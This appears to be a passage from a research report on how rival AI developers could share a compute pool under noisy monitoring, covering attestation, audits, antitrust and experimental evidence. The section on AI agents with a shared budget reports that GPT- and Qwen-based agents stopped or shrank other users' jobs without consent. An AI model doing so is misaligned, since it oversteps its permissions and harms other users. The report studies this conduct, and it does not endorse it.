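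Coverage matters at least as much as accuracy. A developer that knows which of its chips have sensors will break its promise on the others, where a bad signal is no more likely than usual, and then no δ is high enough to prevent it. If it doesn't know, at least about 21 percent of its chips need sensors when there are two developers (own calculation, using the classifier's rates). The sensors' locations would be hard to keep secret if the sensors are probes clamped to cables. A developer could also rent chips from a provider outside the scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that classification gets less accurate when a training run is spread over several providers.

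### Signed reports from the hardware

Hardware attestation is a report of what a machine has loaded, signed with a key built into the chip. It was created to protect customers who run programs on another company's machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that these customers want proof that the machine is running their program, unmodified and in a protected environment. In a pool, a member could instead use the same proof to show the designer what it has loaded.

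On an Nvidia GPU, the report contains measurements identifying the firmware and driver, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The person checking it verifies the signature and compares each measurement with a list of permitted values. Unlike the check on power readings, this is not a statistical test. A false alarm would typically mean that a legitimate update wasn't on the list yet, and a miss would mean that someone had compromised the hardware or that the list permitted too much. The designer can't infer how often either error would occur from the strength of the signature.

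Attestation also leaves out information a rota needs, since a valid report on the driver doesn't show whose turn it is or what the job is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that system software issue certificates describing each workload, which an outsider could later test on a trusted cluster. Someone would still have to make sure that all work is certified.

Some of the same proposals involve meters inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that count clock cycles or other signs of activity, and notes that hardware-backed reports give more confidence that the figures come from the right chips. Members who rent machines could use these reports to check the provider as well as each other. If a developer owns its machines, the designer would need to trust the developer less.

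Network monitoring could provide independent evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that records traffic in and out of a data centre as hashes, short codes that change if the traffic changes. The hashes don't reveal the content, and the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. The tap only collects evidence, so the hit and false-alarm rates depend on whoever later compares the hashes with the declared work. The tap may also slow the data centre's service.

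### Following the data

A data pool's access log shows which account opened which file and when. It costs little and works immediately if members use the data on a shared server. Once a member copies the data to its own machines, the log no longer shows how that member uses it.

A provenance check examines where contributed data came from. Hashes can confirm that a file hasn't changed since the member declared it, but not that the declaration was true or that the member contributed everything it promised. The designer could compare a sample with the original source, which takes longer and may require access to confidential records.

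Before using either check in the model, a designer would need to know how often it flags honest members and how much more often it flags dishonest ones. Those rates depend on what the rules forbid and how similar the members' data are, so rates measured in one pool might be useless in another. A trial with planted violations could measure them. Outside auditors could be tested the same way, but it would take many trials. If an auditor caught 18 of 20 planted violations, its true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 68 to 99 percent (own calculation). With one audit a year, collecting even that much evidence would take 20 years.

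### What the law requires auditors and developers to report

US states have set very different deadlines for reporting safety incidents. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California's law, already in force, allows 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

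None of these rules concerns the use of a shared pool. Taking another member's turn is not a safety incident, and a developer can pass an audit of its safety controls while breaking the rota. These rules are useful here only as examples of how quickly information could arrive.

Whether the reporting deadline is 72 hours or 15 days would matter little for deterrence. At a discount rate of 100 percent a year, a 15-day delay reduces the weight of a penalty by about 4 percent, and a three-day delay by about 1 percent (own calculation). With weekly turns, though, two more turns can pass under a 15-day deadline before the members know whom to penalise. The length of the deadline matters less than the fact that the developer reports on itself.

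Annual audits would be much too slow for impatient developers if each turn had to last until the next audit. With audits that catch 90 percent of cheating and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest turns, two developers could share only if their discount rate were below about 57 percent a year. For three developers, the limit would be 28 percent (own calculations).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further than the state laws in some ways, but it is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

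Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish.

Each company hires its own auditor. That may work for safety, where the company has some interest in finding faults. In a shared pool, a failed audit gives the company's future turns to a rival, so the company has a much stronger reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

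### Would the designer keep its word?

Van der Schaar and colleagues suggested treating the designer as an extra player who moves once, before the others. This leaves out anything the designer might be tempted to do later. The theorem requires the designer to keep measuring even when measurement is expensive, and to announce the actual result even when someone would pay for a different one.

The designer's first temptation is to stop auditing to save money. In the earlier scheme, the designer audits 41 percent of turns, announces only failures, and wrongly fails 5 percent of honest members. If everyone complies, these false alarms are the only visible sign of auditing, and members would see one about once in 49 turns. If the designer secretly stopped auditing, members would have to wait about 145 turns, or 12 years with monthly turns, before the lack of failures became suspicious at the usual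 5 percent level (own calculations).

To prevent this, the designer could choose the audit dates at random in advance and give the members a sealed list of them. The members would open it afterwards to check that the designer hadn't changed the dates to suit someone. Planted violations would show whether the designer looked on those dates.

Stopping developers from influencing the result is harder. In a pool of two developers with equal weights, the inactive one would pay as much for a "good" announcement as the active one would for a "bad" one. The possible designers differ mainly in who pays them and which of these pressures they face.

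**A cloud provider that also builds models** has the cheapest access to usage records and pays for monitoring out of the rent it collects. SpaceX and Google both rent out computing power and develop AI, so this candidate is realistic. If the provider were a member of the pool, it could announce "bad" after every turn of its own. With the noisy signal from earlier, this would gain it 2.25 per turn, almost a quarter of the turn's value (own calculation). But the signal would then no longer depend on what the other member did, so that member would have no reason to stay out.

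A provider outside the pool has less reason to favour a member, but it might protect its largest customer. It would also learn when its rivals were training, even if it could tell nothing about their models from the readings. Attestation and independent meters would limit what it could falsify, but it would still get this information.

**A consortium** could pay for the monitoring from membership fees and hire staff who work for no single developer. Its weakness is its voting rule, because in a pool of five, the four members who lose from a bad signal could vote to disregard it every time. Requiring unanimity to change the rules or overturn an announcement would prevent this, but would also make honest mistakes very hard to correct.

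**A government** can inspect privately owned hardware without the owner's consent if the law allows it, and taxpayers can cover the cost. It doesn't need to keep any member as a customer. But it may favour a national champion, use the findings for other purposes or change the rules after an election, and its promises to private companies are harder to enforce. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a violation. A government could run such investigations, but the announcement would then come later than the sensor's three-second delay suggests.

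**A paid auditor** has skills that it can use for many clients and a reputation to lose. But if the audited developer chooses and pays the auditor, reporting honestly can lose it the contract. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of 0.2 per turn from a client and has a δ of 0.9. If it loses the client, it loses 1.8 in future profits. If outsiders would discover a concealed violation only 10 percent of the time, the penalty for concealment would have to be at least 18, almost the value of two turns on the cluster, to make honesty worthwhile for the auditor (own calculation).

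Paying the auditor from a common fund and assigning it by lot would remove the inactive developer's influence over it, but the active developer could still bribe it to announce a bad result. An auditor on a fixed term, with a second auditor repeating some of its checks, seems the least bad of these arrangements for a small pool. A cloud provider or a tamper-resistant meter could supply the raw readings, so that the auditor would not control both the evidence and the announcement.

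### Efficient for whom?

The theorem counts only the members' payoffs. Suppose "using the cluster together" means that two developers sell rival models at the same time. Each then earns 1, and customers gain 20 from the competition. If only one sells, it earns 10 and customers gain 5. Taking turns raises the developers' total from 2 to 10, as in the original example, but lowers the total including customers from 22 to 15 (own calculation). Jobs that damage each other on a machine and companies that compete away each other's profits can have the same payoff table, so the algorithm works equally well for both.

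The designer would then be running a cartel. The European Commission prosecuted one such intermediary, the Swiss consulting firm AC-Treuhand, for passing sensitive information among competitors and recommending how they should set prices and divide markets. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) ask what an intermediary should reveal to maximize the competing firms' profits.

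In the main model, several firms sell the same product at prices everyone can see, and the firm with the lowest price gets all the customers. Demand changes at random. Only the intermediary observes demand, and it decides in advance how much to disclose. A firm gains the most from undercutting the others when demand is high, so if firms know that demand is high, they have to agree on a lower price to deter undercutting.

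The intermediary can avoid the price cut by hiding how high demand is once it passes some level. Firms do best if the intermediary reveals demand below that level and otherwise says only that demand is above it. Firms then charge the monopoly price for the average demand they expect, so the price stays the same throughout a boom. In some periods this price is higher than a monopolist who knew demand would charge.

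A small example shows how much this can matter (own calculations, using their linear-demand case). Two firms have a δ of 0.5. At a price of p, they can sell 6 − p units in a weak period and 10 − p in a strong one, and both kinds are equally likely. Production costs nothing. In this case, the firms do best if the intermediary reveals nothing.

| | Firms know the demand | Firms know only the average |
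| --- | --- | --- |
| Price in a weak period | 3 | 4 |
| Price in a strong period | 1 | 4 |
| Average profit of both firms together | 9 | 16 |
| Average gain to customers | 22.5 | 10 |

In a weak period, customers pay more than the 3 a monopolist would charge. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that whenever more accurate information would harm customers under a monopoly, giving it to the intermediary also harms them on average. Better information could help or hurt the cartel in their earlier work on cartel privacy, but here it can't hurt the cartel, because the intermediary conceals whatever would lead to lower prices.

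Sugaya and Wolitzky relate their model to RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it pooled competitors' sensitive data to reduce competition. Sugaya and Wolitzky find the limited evidence consistent with their mechanism, but present the model as a benchmark and note that RealPage may have had other objectives.

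They also consider an intermediary that works for customers. In the linear-demand case, it would announce only whether demand was above or below some level, and the high announcement would start a price war. Whether a scheme with two announcements is harmful therefore depends on the designer's objective.

A pool's designer could unintentionally end up in RealPage's position. Usage records for every member might show who was preparing a new model and who had spare capacity. If the designer shared these records with the members, they could use them to time releases or set prices. The rota needs only a schedule and one announcement after each turn.

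### Where competition law stands

AI developers in late 2026 have been debating whether to slow development, and none of them seems to be asking for rules on shared pools. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust law to allow rivals to coordinate a slower pace. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, responded, speaking personally, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

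A private lawsuit followed within days. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit alleges the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

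Enforcers have not rejected all cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said they needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem. The accord commits its six signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Ferguson is a vice chair of the government task force that agreed its deadlines with them.

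Some lawyers think antitrust law already leaves AI developers enough room to coordinate on safety. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether existing principles can identify genuine, narrow safety cooperation or whether companies need clearer guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the call for an exemption as a "ruse", but also propose a way to structure safety talks.

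The best argument for allowing some exchange is that certain information helps people outside the group. A warning about a dangerous flaw lets other developers protect their users, and developers can share it without disclosing prices or release dates. Customers also benefit from a pool that lets small developers use a cluster none of them could afford alone, because they get more models to choose from. The pool's members need to exchange only enough information to run the rota.

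The argument is much weaker for a promise not to train elsewhere during another member's turn, because that promise restricts what developers do with their own machines and may delay new products. The theorem also seemed best suited to this arrangement. The legal risk is probably lower on a shared cluster, but the theorem is rarely needed there.

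## Do people, firms and AI agents behave as the theory says when monitoring is noisy?

People, firms and AI agents behave only partly as the theory says. In laboratory experiments, people cooperate less when a public signal becomes very noisy, as the theory predicts. But a little noise often does no harm, because people tend to let the first bad signal pass, and better signals haven't always raised cooperation or payoffs. Firms in one bidding ring protected their agreement by hiding information from one another. AI agents that share a budget often fail for reasons that have little to do with monitoring. None of this evidence comes from a real pool of AI developers in which someone varied the precision of the monitoring.

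### More noise, less cooperation

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, had 240 students at Ohio State University play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Each game had a 90 percent chance of continuing after every round, which corresponds to a discount factor δ of 0.9. In the noisy treatments, partners never saw each other's choices. They saw only a noisy number that averaged 20 if both cooperated and tended to be lower otherwise. The students learned their earnings only when a game ended, so, as the theory assumes, they could not use their earnings to infer their partner's choices during play.

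The table puts payoffs on a scale from 0, where nobody cooperates, to 1, where both always do. The theoretical maximum is the highest payoff in any equilibrium where both players follow the same public strategy.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Theoretical maximum | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 0 | 0.27 |
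| New partner every round, choices visible | 0 | 0.42 |

Better monitoring raised both cooperation and payoffs, but by less than in theory. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 5.7 cuts the theoretical maximum by about half, but the students' payoff fell by less than a fifth (own calculation). A designer who relied on the theory would therefore have overestimated the value of a precise signal.

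One reason is that students cooperate even when it isn't profitable. Those who met a new partner every round still got 0.42, although they had no ongoing relationship to protect. A company deciding whether to break an agreement worth millions may be less generous than a student playing for about $30.

Students were also more forgiving than the theory's best equilibrium, in which a low enough number ends cooperation for good. They mostly looked at the latest number, cooperated if it was above some level, and went back to cooperating when the numbers recovered.

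These habits took practice. Payoffs were almost the same in every treatment in the first game, but clearly different by the third. The members of a compute pool would play one long game, without practice games against other partners.

### Letting the first bad signal pass

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied this leniency with 384 participants at Harvard. A computer sometimes reversed a player's move, and the partner saw only the resulting move. With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, players cooperated 78 percent of the time without errors, 82 percent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59 percent when it reversed one in eight. Reducing errors from one in eight to one in sixteen raised average payoffs from about 3.4 to 4.7 points per round, and eliminating errors brought no further gain (own calculation, assuming the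 percentages refer to intended moves).

In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, players cooperated 63 to 77 percent of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in comparable games without errors. Many players explained afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* page, part of an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

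In another experiment, players cooperated most when monitoring was noisy but public. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three kinds of monitoring with 206 participants at New York University. Some participants saw their partner's actual choice. Others saw signals that were wrong 10 percent of the time. These signals were either public or private, with each player in the private version seeing only the signal about the other. In the last four games, cooperation averaged 46 percent with perfect monitoring, 58 percent with noisy public signals and 46 percent with noisy private ones.

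The average payoff in this game rises linearly with cooperation, so the higher cooperation under noisy public monitoring raised it from about 30.1 points per round under perfect monitoring to 32.8 (own calculation). This is consistent with Kandori's theorem that a more informative public signal never shrinks the set of payoffs players can achieve, because the players with perfect monitoring earned far less than they could have.

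Leniency again seems to explain much of the difference. Players who had cooperated and then saw a signal of defection cooperated again 55 percent of the time when public signals were noisy, and 41 percent of the time when they knew the signal was accurate. Under noisy public monitoring, players got 58 percent of the possible gain, but would have got only 37 percent if everyone had stopped cooperating for good at the first bad signal. In the published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the effect of noise on efficiency.

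*Disentangling trust from cooperation*, an evolutionary model by Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), suggests a related benefit of watching less. In the model, some players stop checking a partner closely once it has cooperated often enough. This saves effort, and it also means they overlook some honest mistakes that would otherwise start a cycle of retaliation.

Leniency would make the rota harder to sustain, because the rota needs penalties to deter intruders. If the two developers in the cluster example ignored half of all bad signals at random, the lowest workable δ would rise from 0.66 to 0.95, even if the designer recalculated the penalties to compensate (own calculation). But the developers would also have less reason to be lenient than players in a prisoner's dilemma, who keep a profitable partnership going by overlooking a bad signal. In the rota, the active developer gains future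 turns by insisting on the penalty.

Quick reactions can be a disadvantage for the same reason. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long players acting as firms had to wait before changing their output. Reacting quickly should help firms collude because a cheater has less time to profit, but this advantage disappeared when price information was noisy. The result lends some support to Pearce and colleagues' earlier warning that shortening turns can backfire when evidence is noisy.

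### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

In the experiments above, players could punish a partner only by refusing to cooperate. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, let players pay to punish a specific group member. They put 339 students at the University of New South Wales into groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a student could keep 20 tokens or put them into a joint account, which paid 10 tokens to every member. If all three contributed, each got 30 tokens, but a student could get 10 more by keeping the tokens while the other two contributed.

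In half the treatments, the public record was accurate. In the other half, it wrongly showed 10 percent of contributions as failures to contribute. Regular punishment took 3 tokens from the target for every token the punisher spent, and strong punishment took 6.

| Average per round | No punishment | Regular punishment | Strong punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution, accurate record | 5.6 | 12.4 | 17.6 |
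| Contribution, noisy record | 4.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Net earnings, accurate record | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Net earnings, noisy record | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

A more accurate record raised earnings noticeably only when students could punish one another. Otherwise they had little use for the information.

With regular punishment and a noisy record, students earned less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Ambrus and Greiner conclude that regular punishment significantly lowered earnings under noise, but in a direct comparison with the groups that couldn't punish, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

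Noise alone doesn't explain such low earnings. A penalty of about 11 tokens after every record of non-contribution would have deterred a student who cared only about money. Students who always contributed would still have been penalized one round in ten, leaving each with about 28.5 tokens per round after the cost of punishing (own calculation). In practice, students punished less systematically, and those punished after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round.

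The rota's penalties waste nothing, but an honest developer that loses turns to a false alarm might still react as the students did.

Leaving penalties to a central authority may help. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, a 2016 article in *Frontiers in Behavioral Neuroscience*, compares punishment by peers and by a central authority. With moderate noise, peer punishment escalated and was often directed at people who had cooperated. Central punishment largely avoided this but didn't increase cooperation.

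### A signal that proves cheating

In theory, the efficient outcome is easier to sustain if some signals can occur only when somebody has cheated. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested this with students at the University of Konstanz and analysed the choices of 136 of them. Both players saw a signal about each player's choice, and each signal was wrong 20 percent of the time. In one treatment, the two signals always matched if the players had made the same choice. A mismatch therefore proved that one of them had defected, and the player who had cooperated knew it was the other. In the control treatment, the errors were independent, so a mismatch could also occur when both players had cooperated.

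Cooperation can be an equilibrium with matching signals if δ is at least 0.54, but with independent signals only if δ is at least 0.81. The experiment used a δ of 0.8, so the theory predicts cooperation only with matching signals. Players cooperated 78 percent of the time with matching signals and 79 percent with independent ones. Their payoffs were nearly the same in both treatments (own calculation).

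The players understood the signals. About 56 percent of those with matching signals used strategies that responded to a mismatch, and most of this group stopped cooperating for good when they saw one. With independent signals, about 76 percent cooperated whatever they saw. Matching signals made cheating easier to prove but also made players harsher, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Players could chat for two minutes before each game, which probably made them more trusting. The δ of 0.8 was also only slightly too low for cooperation with independent signals. Even so, the result is a reason not to improve a signal while leaving the response to the players. The algorithm of van der Schaar and colleagues sets both the signal and the penalty, so a pool that used it would have less of this problem if its members followed the algorithm.

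### Do people take turns?

To share a cluster efficiently, developers have to take turns as well as hold back. Pairs often take turns when doing so is in both players' interest. Most of the equally patient pairs did so in the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, though those players could chat and saw every action.

People don't always take turns when they can share in other ways. *Which way to cooperate* reports on repeated two-player games in which each player privately learns how much entering is worth to them, and entering hurts the other player. Cooperative pairs alternated when the values were similar, but when the values varied widely, pairs settled on entering only if the value was above a cutoff.

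Strong interference favours taking turns over entering only with urgent jobs, even when developers' needs vary quite a lot. Suppose using the cluster alone is worth 10 to a developer with an urgent job and less to one with a routine job, each kind of job is equally likely, and joint use gives each developer 1. If both enter only with urgent jobs, they collide a quarter of the time and leave the cluster idle another quarter, so their combined payoff averages 5.5. Alternating does better if a routine job is worth more than 1 (own calculations).

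Lasting inequality between players seems to be a bigger obstacle. *The Courtesy Game* (Heinrich, Meemann and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper on dilemmas with unequal payoffs, finds that efficient turn-taking emerged only when partners stayed together, and then only in a few groups where certain players took the lead. A designer could provide that lead by naming the active developer, but would still need a schedule that the developers accept.

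In these experiments, players could settle into a fixed pattern. Under the efficient rota, an honest developer would sometimes lose a turn because of a false alarm, and it's unclear whether people would accept that.

### A bidding ring that kept its winning bid secret

Firms have much more at stake than students, but it is harder to see what they know and why they act. Green and Porter thought the American rail cartel of the 1880s fitted their theory of price wars. Aoyagi and Fréchette describe a 1994 study of the same cartel by Glenn Ellison that only partly supports the theory. Ellison found that the cartel kept prices closer to the monopoly level than earlier estimates had suggested. But the threat of price wars looked too weak to deter cheating, and there were signs of secret price cuts, which the theory doesn't predict.

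Members of a bidding ring face a similar temptation. They agree who will win a contract, and the others submit bids that are meant to lose. Any of these designated losers could take the contract by bidding slightly less than the chosen winner. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) studies a ring whose rule was to keep the chosen winner's bid secret from the designated losers when it was worried about defection. A loser who wanted to defect then had to guess how low to bid and might not win the contract.

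Hiding the winning bid from the losers is of little use if they can guess it, so in the model of Kawai and colleagues, the chosen winner also picks its bid partly at random. For example, suppose the buyer will pay up to 100, the work costs any firm 80, and a loser keeps to the agreement as long as it can't gain more than 10 by breaking it. If the losers know the winning bid, the winner can't bid more than 90. If it bid 100, a loser could undercut it and earn almost 20.

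Suppose the winner draws its bid at random between 90 and 100 and tells nobody. A loser who bids 95 would earn 15 from the contract but has only an even chance of winning it, so its expected profit is 7.5. Its best bid is just under 90, which wins for certain and earns almost 10, but that isn't enough to make it defect. The winner earns 15 on average instead of 10 (own calculations). The ring needs some way to stop the winner from bidding 100 every time, since the losers would soon notice.

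Kawai and colleagues fitted their model to the ring's bids and estimated that randomising may increase profits by about 56 percent. This figure comes from the model, not from comparing the ring's profits with and without secrecy. It is also based on only one ring, which was caught.

The case shows that withholding information can replace some monitoring. Secrecy made defection less profitable, though no easier to detect. In the two-developer cluster, halving an intruder's gain from 1 to 0.5 would lower the required δ from 0.66 to 0.57 with the same noisy signal (own calculation). A pool could try this by telling the inactive developer to stay out without revealing what the active developer is running or when its most important job will start.

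The ring hid a plan rather than results. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research showing that cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to share their members' sales figures. Those figures showed who had sold too much, so members could compensate one another by trading among themselves. But the graphite cartel described earlier hid its members' past sales, so these cases don't support a general rule of publishing results and hiding plans.

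### AI agents with a shared budget

AI developers may eventually let AI agents submit and manage their jobs on a shared cluster. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Worse Together*. In one of their four environments, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight language model budget that was too small for all their jobs. Either one agent acted for all the researchers, or each researcher had a separate agent. The table shows how much of the best possible value the agents achieved with two Anthropic models.

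| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents without messages | 7% | 2% |

Many of the agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the theory of van der Schaar and colleagues, the danger is that developers use the resource when they should stay out. In these teams, too few agents used it, and none of them took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most.

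Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with these takeovers usually produced more value than other episodes of the same scenario, perhaps because the takeovers freed budget for more important jobs. A rule that deterred every takeover could therefore have lowered the total value.

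More information didn't reliably help either. In a second environment, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. Opus 5 agents that couldn't message one another succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for those that could. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 percent of the cases where the Opus 5 team missed the deadline. Clearer instructions raised the team's success rate from about 70 to 95 percent, above the 84 percent for a single agent acting for everyone.

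Priorities set in advance also helped when agents shared the machines that test software before a release. Separate agents achieved about 80 percent of the best possible value, and a single agent about 92 percent. When the separate agents knew the order of priority and had a leader who dropped the last item, they reached 97 percent. This gives some support for having a designer announce whose turn it is, though the agents were following a priority order rather than responding to penalties.

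These experiments don't test the repeated game. Each episode ends when the night's budget or the morning's appointments run out, so an agent that gives way can't expect a turn later in return. The experiments therefore can't show whether language models would learn to alternate. The agents also have no profits or shareholders, and their behavior might be quite different with another model or prompt.

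Agents built on the same model can also cause problems by reacting to an announcement in the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made nearly all of them take the same road. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't all end up on one road.

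Giving the agents different information can prevent this. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs with no extra information, 5.1 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Gemini agents also did best with different numbers, while Haiku agents made the same choice in every condition. A rota has a similar advantage over a general warning that the cluster is busy, because it assigns one developer's agent to go ahead and the others to wait.
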